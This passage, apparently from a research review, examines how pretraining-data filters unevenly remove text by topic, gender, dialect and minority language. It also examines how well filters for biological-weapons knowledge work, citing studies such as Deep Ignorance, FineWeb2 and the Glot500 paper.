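| Occupation | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% | 0.69 |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% | 0.93 |

Topic made much more difference than region. Lucy and colleagues read pages from the filters' lowest-scoring topics and found many lists of product names and specifications whose original content had probably been pictures. Losing these from a text corpus may not matter much. Psychotherapists' pages, which are closer to the safety-relevant content in this audit, were among the least affected, with 17% removed.

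Quality models have stronger and more varied biases. Lucy and colleagues simulated a lenient filter that removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and a harsh one that kept only the highest-scoring 10%. With a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, the lenient filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents', while the harsh filter kept 38% of news correspondents' pages, nearly four times the average. With a classifier trained only on the Reddit-linked pages, the harsh filter kept 43% of game developers' pages. Both classifiers largely scored pages by how similar their subjects were to those in the reference text.

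The filters differed most on personal writing. Blogs were among the topics that three of the quality classifiers removed most, but fastText, which identifies languages, gave them some of its highest scores for English, and the Gopher rules removed only 19%. Still, all ten filters favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, partly because the organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

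Specialised vocabulary widened the gaps between occupations. When a filter already favoured an occupation, pages that used more of that occupation's own terms generally scored even higher. In the lowest-scoring occupations, technical language did not help or lowered the score. Less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower on all five quality models. A country's GDP was not significantly related to its scores.

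The regional differences appear mostly with programs that identify English, and topic and page length do not fully explain them. Lucy and colleagues looked at paragraphs that these programs had not recognised as English and found two reasons. Some paragraphs were in English but contained names of products, people or places from outside the English-speaking world. Others were in another language, on pages that mixed two languages or printed a translation beside the English. A company in Warsaw that puts Polish and English on the same page can have both removed, because pipelines usually keep or reject whole documents.

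The true regional loss is probably larger. AboutMe excludes every page with a fastText score for English of 0.5 or less, so the pages most likely to fail an English-language filter were never in the sample. The location labels are 91% accurate and cover only 63% of the websites. The ten filters also ran separately, whereas a real pipeline would apply several in a row.

### Mentions of women and men

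Stranisci and Hardmeier tested how filters treat text about different groups of people, whereas the audits of dialects and websites looked at who wrote the text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from a 2024 crawl and used Wikidata, a public database, to find the gender and origin of the people named in them. They call people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans "post-colonial". The samples contained an average of 128,025 mentions each. Stranisci and Hardmeier then applied seven filters and counted the mentions in the text that each filter removed.

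| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
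| Similarity to Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Four of the five harm filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men of the same origin. Perspective hardly distinguished between the groups. Both quality filters removed mentions of men more often.

Harm filters used alone make women's underrepresentation worse, as Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude, but quality filters have a much larger effect. If the Shutterstock list and the Reddit-based filter acted independently, running both would keep 64% of the mentions of Western women and 54% of those of Western men, raising women's share of Western mentions from 20.6% to 23.6%. Stranisci and Hardmeier give the quality results less weight because these filters do not target harm, but an auditor of the final dataset would still have to count their effects.

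The gender gap also depends on how the text describes people. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common occupations in the full sample. Men's occupations were much the same in the removed text as in the full sample. Part of the gap therefore comes from removing pornography, which is the Shutterstock list's purpose. Other matches look like errors. The five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list, which targets hate speech, included "married to" and "of white".

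Both quality filters slightly increased the share of text that a harm filter had flagged, so they did not make up for the harm filters' mistakes. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones (Stranisci and Hardmeier give both 90.5% and 93.5%). The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

The experiment covers only people with a Wikidata entry, most of whom are well known. For the word lists, it counts removed sentences, but C4's pipeline deletes the entire document, so losses from the Shutterstock list would be greater than the table shows.

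A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), extended the analysis from famous names to general references to gender and nationality. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people. The rates were 61.4% for women, 47.3% for men and 99.3% for Central Americans.

The team calculated these figures only for sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so they are not removal rates. Suppose two groups have 1,000 sentences each. For the first group, the word list flags ten sentences and the other filters flag none, so its rate is 100%. For the second, the word list flags 100 sentences and another filter flags 100 different ones, so its rate is 50%, even though the word list has removed ten times as many sentences about that group. The result for women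 agrees with the earlier experiment, which measured removal from the whole sample. The results for transgender people and Central Americans still need a comparison of that kind.

Stranisci and colleagues also tested three guardrails, models that screen what users ask a deployed system and what it answers. In the same set of sentences, all three flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often than mentions of men and cisgender people. Two of them agreed moderately well with the Shutterstock list. Filters could therefore remove text about a group before training, and guardrails could then block more of what its members ask about themselves, although the study tested sentences from web pages, not real conversations.

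### Style and the educational classifiers

Recent pipelines rely less on word lists and more on classifiers that score how educational a page is. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether these scores respond to content or to style. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Three classifiers then scored both versions from 0 to 5.

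After rewriting, the average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two classifiers rose by slightly more. Between 5% and 7% of the documents passed the usual threshold of 3 only after rewriting. Average scores rose in each of the 26 subject domains that the team examined. The original documents' scores also varied widely by domain, with science near the top.

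Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz worry mainly about poor pages getting in, but their result matters just as much for good pages that are kept out. If changing a page's style is enough to get it admitted, the classifier must be rejecting some pages for their style. It could reject sound advice in a forum post that it would accept in an encyclopedia. The experiment did not include dialects, so it gives no rate for them. The rewriting model may also have altered some content despite its instructions.

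The labels used to train the classifiers are partly at fault. Three students scored 100 of the documents using the instructions that FineWeb's developers had given to a language model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. These were the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the benefit of such classifiers to the poor text they discard, rather than to a close resemblance between the text they keep and the high-quality reference set. It also found that they can pick up irrelevant features such as text length. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German training data, reports a manual check of English pages that FineWeb-Edu's measure had scored low. Most had real faults, but a "non-negligible amount" contained useful information that wasn't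 presented as teaching material. A filter like this can improve a model's average performance while removing a good deal of text that some people need.

### Spam, stereotypes and real losses

Developers can argue that much of the missing text deserved to be removed, and the audits partly support them. Deas and colleagues' annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of these did not seem to be written by a human. Some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. Nearly 15% of the labelled documents overlapped substantially with song lyrics before the blocklist was applied, and 12% did afterwards. The blocklist also lowered the proportion of texts that the annotators considered stereotyped or inappropriate for a model to produce, though about a quarter of the remaining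 texts still seemed stereotyped.

Judgements of this kind are hard to turn into a removal rule. The annotators agreed well on whether a native speaker had written a text, but on stereotypes they agreed no more than chance would predict. In the 2026 follow-up, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. That figure does not apply to filtered text in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information. For example, Dolma's toxicity classifier had flagged a description of how to examine a wart. The students saw reason to remove some advertisements for sex work as degrading and to keep others because they made the workers visible.

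Reading more documents can show whether the text is genuine, though it will not settle disputes about values. For C4, the auditor needs the proportion of labelled documents that are real dialect writing, separately for the removed set and the kept set. Deas and colleagues instead report confirmation rates by the model's confidence. A calculation can still show how much the answer might change. The blocklist removed 166,428 labelled documents and left 280,604. Suppose that 42% of those left are genuine, as in the confidence bands that the annotators checked.

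| Genuine share of removed documents | Genuine documents removed | Loss of genuine documents |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99,857 | 46% |
| 42% | 69,900 | 37% |
| 20% | 33,286 | 22% |
| 6% | 9,986 | 8% |

The blocklist removed 7.6% of all documents, so the developers' reply would explain the whole disparity only if fewer than about 6% of the removed documents were genuine. The annotators found a much higher proportion in every band, even the one where the model did worst. The calculation assumes that the 42% also holds for the many labelled documents with lower probabilities, and that the model overlooks dialect writing equally often in both sets. Native speakers could test the first assumption by reading a few hundred randomly chosen labelled documents from each set, without knowing which set each document came from. Their findings could also replace the guesses in the left-hand column.

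## What happens to text in minority languages?

A multilingual pipeline assigns each page one of hundreds of language labels, while an English-only pipeline just checks whether the page is in English. The label then determines which thresholds, word lists and rules apply to the page. A language can lose text when its pages are mislabeled, when the label is too uncertain, or when a page mixes languages. Rules designed for English may also reject ordinary writing in another language, and a quality classifier may have been trained without good examples of that language.

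### Corpora in the wrong language

In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues reported an early audit, done by hand, of 205 corpora, each consisting of one language's text in one of five public datasets. Volunteers read up to 100 lines from each corpus. They found no usable lines in 15 corpora, and fewer than half of the lines they read were usable in 87.

The results varied widely within a single dataset. In CCAligned, which pairs web sentences with their translations, 5% of the Javanese sample and 13% of the Tagalog sample were correct. For Urdu, 100% of the sample in the usual script was correct, compared with 0.5% of the sample in Latin letters. In mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

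The language identifier has no label for Twi, so it labels Twi pages as a similar-looking language, Hawaiian. Kreutzer and colleagues call such cases "out-of-model cousins". The Twi pages stay in the dataset, but a search for Twi will not find them, and they make the Hawaiian corpus look larger than it is. Comparing label counts before and after filtering would not reveal the mistake.

On average, 72% of mC4's sentences were correct when every audited language counted equally, and 93% when languages were weighted by size. The weighted average hid the problems in smaller languages because English and a few other large languages dominate the dataset, and their text was nearly perfect.

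The volunteers read only text that the pipelines had kept, so their percentages measure how much of a corpus is usable, not how much of the language the filters removed. A corpus of flawless Shona could still be missing nine tenths of the Shona in the pool. The method needs few resources, and an auditor could also apply it to removed text. It doesn't always require speakers of the language. On a subset of CCAligned, non-speakers' judgements of whether a line was correct matched those of proficient speakers 79% of the time on average, ranging from 64% for Turkish to 96% for Bambara.

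*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a much newer identifier. The dataset is the non-English companion to FineWeb and has 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Its identifier, GlotLID, has labels for 1,880 languages, compared with 107 for the one used in mC4. Even so, GlotLID labelled two terabytes of text, most of it English and German, as Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and little presence online.

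A later rule should have caught this, because it requires each document to contain at least two of the language's most common words. But the team had taken those words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where many articles are untranslated copies of English ones, so the list included English words. With a corrected list, the rule removed more than 99% of the text labeled Dagbani. Most of what it removed was English and German, because false positives far outnumbered real Dagbani documents, as often happens when detecting a rare category. An auditor who relied on the labels would calculate a retention rate below 1% and wrongly report a near-total loss of Dagbani.

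### Checking labels with character n-grams

N-gram statistics can find some of these errors automatically. Imani, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Glot500*, collected text in 2,266 languages from about 150 sources and trained a small model on each language's corpus. Each model predicts a character from the two before it. The team then measured how well each model predicted the text of every other language, using perplexity (lower is better). If PP(M₁, L₂) is the perplexity of the first language's model on the second language's text, the divergence between the two languages is

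D(L₁, L₂) = max[PP(M₁, L₂), PP(M₂, L₁)].

Taking the larger value means that two corpora count as close only if each one's model predicts the other's text well. For example, if a corpus is half Dagbani and half English, its model may predict English quite well, but an English model will do badly on the Dagbani half, so the divergence stays high.

For each corpus, Imani and colleagues found the language with the lowest divergence from it. If the two languages belonged to different families, someone checked the corpus by hand and either corrected its label or removed it. This test would probably have flagged FineWeb2's Dagbani corpus, whose nearest neighbour would have been English or German. It could also have caught the Twi in the Hawaiian corpus if the collection included a genuine Twi corpus to compare it with. But it would have missed the Kinyarwanda labelled as Shona, because both are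 Bantu languages. A partly contaminated corpus can also pass, as the half-English example shows.

A simpler rule removed many languages from this collection. The team trained its final model only on languages with more than 30,000 sentences (or similar short passages) in a given script, which left 511 of the 2,266 languages. The paper states this rule, so this loss was reported.

### Uncertain labels and mixed pages

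Text with the correct language label can still be removed if its confidence score is below the threshold, which mC4 set at 0.7 for every language. Penedo and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each language, one standard deviation below its median score but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. They also published how much text various thresholds would remove in nine test languages. Where a language's exact threshold falls between two of the published ones, the next table gives a range.

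| Language | Removed at a threshold of 0.7 | FineWeb2's threshold | Removed at FineWeb2's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3% | 0.88 | 5% |
| Chinese | 15–20% | 0.74 | 15–20% |
| French | 5–10% | 0.82 | 12–15% |
| Hindi | 20–25% | 0.68 | 20–25% |
| Russian | under 3% | 0.90 | 3–5% |
| Swahili | over 70% | 0.30 | 64% |
| Telugu | 25% | 0.70 | 25% |
| Thai | under 3% | 0.90 | 3.5% |
| Turkish | 5% | 0.88 | 10–14% |

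A single threshold of 0.7 would remove more than 70% of the text labelled Swahili but only 3% of the Arabic, so a uniform rule can affect languages very unequally. These figures are based on GlotLID's scores and don't measure what mC4 itself lost.

Swahili loses 64% of its text even at its own lenient threshold. Much of that was probably noise or other languages, because models trained on the stricter selections did better. The Swahili model scored 8.8% with no threshold, 10.9% at 0.3 and 11.6% at 0.54, on a scale where guessing scores zero. These scores don't measure how much genuine Swahili the threshold removed. To estimate that, an auditor would need a Swahili speaker to read a sample of the rejected pages.

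Filtering may have removed some Hindi text for no benefit. The best Hindi results came from thresholds that removed 5% to 10% of the text, but the formula's threshold removes at least 20%. The scores differed by only about half a percentage point, so the difference could be due to chance.

Kreutzer and colleagues measured more directly how much correct text stricter filtering removes. They ran a stronger language identifier over CCAligned and compared its decisions with the volunteers' labels. The share of correct text rose from 8% to 80% for Lingala and from 2% to 33% for Oromo, but the filtering also removed half of the correct sentences in each language.

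Pages that mix languages can fail these thresholds, just as they can fail an English filter. If a page contains both Swahili and English and the English part is large enough, the page never reaches FineWeb2, which draws only on pages that FineWeb's English filter rejected. The Swahili text then ends up in an English dataset if it passes that dataset's other filters. OSCAR, another audited dataset, avoids part of this problem by identifying the language of each line.

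### Rules designed for English

Pages with the correct language label still have to pass rules on form, which are often based on what English text looks like. For example, mC4 includes a page only if it has at least three lines of 200 or more characters. In Chinese, one or two characters often make up a word, so a line needs much more content to reach 200 characters than it does in English.

Penedo and colleagues tested FineWeb's English settings on the nine languages. With those settings, two of the three groups of rules would have either removed over 75% of the text in at least one language or removed nothing, so the team did not train a model on the results. They adapted several thresholds instead. For average word length and some other rules, they chose the value that would remove the same share of a language's text as the English setting removes of English.

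Other rules stayed the same for every language, including the minimum of 50 words. Turkish can express "in our houses" as one word, *evlerimizde*, so a Turkish page needs more content than an English one to reach 50 words. Many small languages also have no word-splitting program, so the pipeline uses one made for a related language. For Sicilian and Neapolitan, for instance, it uses the Italian one.

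The team applied a further filter only to small languages, because some of their corpora consisted mostly of text in a larger, related language. For about a third of the languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the words that distinguish the language from others, and the team removed such documents. This rule can wrongly remove text in English-based pidgins, because few of their words distinguish them from English. The team therefore restored documents whose web address suggested the language, for example through its name or a country's domain ending. The filter might still remove genuine pidgin posts on general-purpose sites.

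Auditors can measure some of these losses because the FineWeb2 team also released a version of the dataset from before the rules ran, but that version already lacks the pages that failed the language threshold.

### Rare languages as statistical noise

FineWeb2 filters each language separately. If a developer filters a multilingual collection as a whole, a language can lose text simply because it is rare in that collection. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, propose a fast filter based on how common each token is in the whole collection. It discards documents whose average log token frequency is far from the median, or whose spread of frequencies is unusual. In a mostly English collection, Turkish tokens are rare, so a well-written Turkish page can score like garbled text.

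The team added Turkish text to an English corpus in different amounts and flagged the 10% of all documents with the most extreme averages. When the Turkish text was 1% of the size of the English text, the filter flagged 50% of it. At 10% of the size it flagged 24%, and at equal size 13%. The relative retention of Turkish at 1% would be about 0.55. When Chinese text was added at 1%, the filter flagged nearly all of it.

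Seo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a handful of pages and the filter stops removing the language once there is enough of it. But the experiment measured only which documents the filter flagged, not what a model could have learned from them. A developer might also combine several collections that each contain a little Turkish. Filtering each collection separately could remove much of its Turkish, even if the total would have been enough to learn from.

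They acknowledge that filtering prunes minority languages, but they measure the harm through programming languages, which are only a stand-in for natural ones. Their English corpus contained some program code, and they tested models on arithmetic, algorithms and similar tasks. The model trained on unfiltered text scored 13.2 on these tasks, while models trained on filtered text scored 11.1 with the new filter and 7.9 with one based on perplexity. Across all types of task, both filters raised the average score, from 5.8 to 9.2 with the new filter and to 8.2 with the perplexity filter.

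Code is only loosely comparable to a minority language. It made up 13% of the corpus, a far larger share than most minority languages have, and much of the drop under the perplexity filter came from a test of completing sequences of brackets. The study didn't test any model in a minority language. One suggested remedy might still help. When the team added more code to the text used for counting token frequencies, the score on these tasks rose from 11.1 to 12.2, and a developer could add text in a minority language in the same way.

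### Changes within a surviving language

A filtered dataset can keep text in a language but lose most of its variety. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script combinations, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues attribute this partly to how little text exists online in many languages, and partly to the language identifier, whose only clean training examples in a language were often Bible translations. The identifier may be less confident about a forum post than about scripture, which would make everyday writing more likely to fall below the confidence threshold, but the team did not test this.

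Quality classifiers also need examples. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) labelled 50 Romanian texts by hand and added 50 texts translated from FineWeb-Edu, which kept their educational scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier. They used these 100 texts to choose a language model, which then labelled about a million Romanian pages for educational value, topic and format. They trained a smaller classifier on those labels and used it to filter the Romanian part of FineWeb2.

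The filtered Romanian text had notably less about science, mathematics and technology than English text filtered for educational value, and more about business and food. Food made up a similar share of the text in both languages before filtering, but the Romanian classifier increased that share and the English one reduced it. Negoiță and colleagues show these shifts only in charts. Different classifiers labelled the topics in the two languages, so some of the gap may come from the labelling. Even so, a model trained further on the filtered Romanian did better on three translated benchmarks than one trained on unfiltered Romanian.

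*Repetition over Diversity*, the German study from April 2026, makes a stronger case for strict filtering. Its developers kept the 24.5 million of 496 million German documents (4.9%) that were coherent, informative and educational. They trained one 350-million-parameter model on about 3.6 passes through this selection, and another on a single pass through a random sample as long as all those passes combined. The model trained on the selection averaged 39.2 on six benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for the other. The gap was slightly larger between models with a billion parameters. At 350 million parameters, the model trained on the selection still scored higher when the team doubled the training and repeated the selection about seven times.

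Strict filtering did not help in every case. Another team's German selection kept 14% of the documents and scored 33.1, slightly below the random sample. The result may not carry over to small languages either, as noted in the study. Only 203 of FineWeb2's language-script combinations have at least 10,000 documents. Keeping 4.9% of any of the others would leave fewer than 500 documents.

### Refusals and harm detection

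Neither the Romanian nor the German benchmarks tested whether the models refuse dangerous requests or recognise threats. The developers of the German models state that they did not assess toxicity, bias or safety. It is therefore an inference that these losses weaken safeguards, as it is for dialects. However, a model that learned a language mainly from scripture and encyclopedia articles has probably seen few threats written in it.

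Translation could also pass errors on to safeguards. Kreutzer and colleagues note that developers often train translation systems on web corpora, then use them to translate training data for other models. Across 21 languages, one such system's translation quality correlated at 0.73 with the estimated number of correct sentences in each language's corpus, and at 0.66 with corpus size alone. The audit also found supposed translations with different facts from the original, such as "24 March 2018" paired with the Portuguese for 14 November 2018. If a developer used a system trained on such pairs to translate examples of safe medical answers, the translations could give the wrong doses.

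A model that is weak in a language may also be able to do less harm in it, since a model that can barely write Dagbani can't give clear dangerous instructions in it. This makes refusal rates hard to interpret. A model may fail to answer a harmful request because it detected the danger or because it couldn't parse the question. An evaluator can distinguish these causes by asking harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same language and checking whether the model answers them correctly.

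## Does filtering for dangerous knowledge remove the right documents?

A filter for dangerous knowledge can miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones, and an auditor needs to measure both errors. Filter recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes. Filter precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous.

### Rare targets and false positives

Suppose a pool holds a billion documents and 0.1% of them are targets. The filter removes 95% of the targets and, by mistake, 1% of everything else.

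| | Targets | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Removed | 950,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Kept | 50,000 | 989,010,000 |

About 91% of the removed documents are harmless, and 50,000 targets get through. If e is the targets' share of the pool, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = e × r / [e × r + (1 − e) × f].

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision from 9% to 49% but leave the same 50,000 targets in the dataset. A lower threshold might raise recall to 99%, leaving 10,000 targets. If it also raised the false-positive rate to 5%, the filter would remove 50 million harmless documents and its precision would fall to 2%.

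Filters make most of their mistakes on text that resembles the target, so an overall false-positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that every harmless field keeps 99% of its documents. If public health made up 1% of this pool, it would have 10 million documents, and all 9.99 million false positives could come from it. The filter would then have removed nearly the whole field while keeping 98.9% of the pool. No real filter is likely to be so lopsided, but the overall rate isn't enough to rule this out.

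Precision is fairly easy to check by hand. Reading 400 randomly chosen removed documents gives an estimate within about five percentage points. Recall is much harder, because only one kept document in 20,000 is a target. An auditor who read 1,000 random kept documents would have about a 5% chance of finding a target.

### The *Deep Ignorance* pipeline

*Deep Ignorance* documents a filter of this kind in detail. Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University wanted to train models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used the topics of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology related to such weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test's creators had also collected 24,453 papers on its topics and 66,360 on general biology.

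The first stage is a blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the target papers, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The team kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers, which left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass without further checks. In the pretraining data, 91.58% of documents passed this way.

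A classifier can then review the documents that the blocklist flags. The team trained it on 198,184 documents, about a third of them targets. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite some as lectures, articles and exams. The team also added about 75,000 flagged web pages labelled by a language model. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Long documents are therefore more likely to be removed. If each harmless chunk has a 1% chance of scoring too high, independently of the others, a textbook of ten chunks has about a 10% chance of removal.

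The team deliberately over-filtered to miss few targets. Its strong filter uses only the blocklist and removes every document it flags. That is 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36% of the documents used for annealing, a shorter final phase of training on a mixture with more science and instructions. The weak filter treats pretraining documents the same way but adds the classifier for annealing, where it removes 4.96%. The team replaced those documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science similar.

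On a labelled test set, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. That precision does not apply to the training data, because 36% of the test documents were targets. Precision can't exceed the share of documents that are targets divided by the share that the filter removes. If targets made up 0.1% of the pretraining documents, at most 1.2% of the strong filter's removals would be correct.

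The classifier allows a rough guess at the share of the strong filter's removals that were correct. With the classifier's threshold raised to 0.5, the two-stage pipeline removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If those were exactly the documents that should be removed, about 11% of the strong filter's removals would be correct, and the other 31 million documents would be harmless. The team released a model trained with the higher threshold, but the published results don't include its scores, so they don't show how much protection would be lost by using this much lighter filter.

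### A dozen removed documents

The team did not measure its filters' accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, but acknowledges that their false-positive rates are probably high. An appendix shows 12 documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing data, two chosen at random from each of six sources.

Several are medical texts, such as a review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. Others have nothing to do with biology, such as a news report on oil prices and an article on a college basketball tournament, both of which mention COVID-19, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The classifier reviewed all of these and still rejected them. The team found that non-technical writing about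 the pandemic was a common false positive. It also suspects that translation exercises caused errors in the classifier, which was trained only on English.

Most of the removed annealing documents were scientific papers or pages from the general web corpus, and the two filters largely agreed on both sources. Their agreement is weak evidence that the removals were correct, because the team used the same target papers to build the blocklist and train the classifier.

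Losing the entry on antibiotics might matter in a way that losing a basketball article hardly does. Twelve documents are too few to show how often such losses occurred, and the total number removed doesn't show it either. The team withheld the removed pretraining documents as a precaution, but the source corpus and filtering code are public, so an outside auditor could probably recreate the removed set and label a sample by subject.

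### What the models' scores show

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. It repeated a little text for the filtered models so that all of them trained on the same amount. Before testing for hazardous knowledge, the team discarded 405 WMDP-Bio questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. It also ran a "cloze" version of the test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

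The next table shows the results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and the last column is the average of the scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter in pretraining / annealing | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist / blocklist (strong) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
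| Blocklist / both stages (weak) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Both stages / both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Both stages / blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

The cloze scores fell to about chance, and the team infers that its filters' recall was high enough. That inference is reasonable for these models, but even the unfiltered model scored only 36% to 43%, and a larger model with more training might learn more from any target documents the filters missed. The multiple-choice scores also remained about ten points above chance, which could reflect leftover knowledge or skill at eliminating wrong answers.

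The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of target text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. But they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This is a weakness in the safeguard, but it also indicates that the models could still read a biology abstract.

The general scores are less informative than they look. The weak filter's model beat the unfiltered one by 1.8 points on average, almost entirely because it scored 54.05% against 47.08% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Another table in the same paper gives the unfiltered model 51.87% on LAMBADA, and using that table's scores reduces the average gain to 0.5 points. The amount of filtering also doesn't fully explain the differences in MMLU scores. The model trained with both filtering stages throughout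 had fewer documents removed from its training data than the weak filter's model, yet scored 0.9 points lower.

A benchmark average has the same defect as an overall divergence, because one small category barely affects it. If all 57 MMLU subjects count equally and a model's virology score drops from 45% to the 25% expected from guessing, its MMLU score falls by 0.35 points and the average of the four tests by 0.09, which is well within the unexplained variation. The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU could come from about five such drops or from a slight decline in every subject.

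The design of the tests makes it even harder to tell what happened to neighbouring fields. The team left virology and medical genetics out of its measures of harmless knowledge because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. It tested school and college biology as one group and the other 53 subjects as another, so clinical knowledge and professional medicine were averaged with law and history. The team claims only that unrelated abilities did not suffer. Its results can't show whether harmless virology survived, and it didn't draw a boundary between harmless and dangerous virology because it adopted the benchmark's definition of the target.

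### When the filter and the test share a definition

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models were trained on the same number of documents.

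Filtering lowered the model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. At the same threshold, performance did not drop significantly on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or chemistry and biology. More aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the filter's target.

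Chen and colleagues do not report what share of documents the filter removed. They read samples of flagged documents and found that these matched the target, but they give no sample size or error rate. The two thirds that remained could therefore come from low recall, from questions a model can answer using general science, or both.

They had no labelled documents for their classifier tests, so they had a language model write some. The best classifier on this synthetic set used the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a much smaller one. But when they combined the two in a two-step filter on real data, hazardous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A high F1 score on a test set therefore gives auditors poor evidence of recall on the pool.

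The synthetic harmful documents were answers to questions from WMDP, the family of tests that includes WMDP-Bio, and the finished models were also tested on WMDP. The synthetic harmless documents were answers to MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which were also used to test the models on harmless science. In *Deep Ignorance*, the papers used to build the blocklist came from a collection that includes the sources of WMDP-Bio's questions. If WMDP omits some kind of hazardous text, the filter could miss it and the failure would not show in the test score. An audit of recall needs examples chosen by specialists who did not help build the filter.

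### Filtering words instead of documents

When a long, useful page contains one dangerous paragraph, a document filter must either remove the whole page or keep the paragraph. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. GPT-2's developers removed most French from its training data, but the model still picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers instead tried to filter out medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a related field. One method, loss masking, leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. The other, removal, masks the loss and also replaces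 those tokens with a placeholder.

The first experiments trained 521-million-parameter models at thresholds that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed biology ability less than filtering documents did. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens was much more effective than filtering documents. An unfiltered model needed less than a 7,000th of the computation to match the token-removal model's performance on medical text, and about a 30th to match the document-filtered model's.

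Filtering mostly spared subjects outside medicine. The models trained on filtered tokens scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly lower than the unfiltered model on biology, with no change in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. But Rathi and Radford define medicine to include virology, immunology and the study of disease, and count virology questions as part of the medical test. Losing virology knowledge counted as a success in this experiment, so the results can't show that a narrower filter would preserve it.

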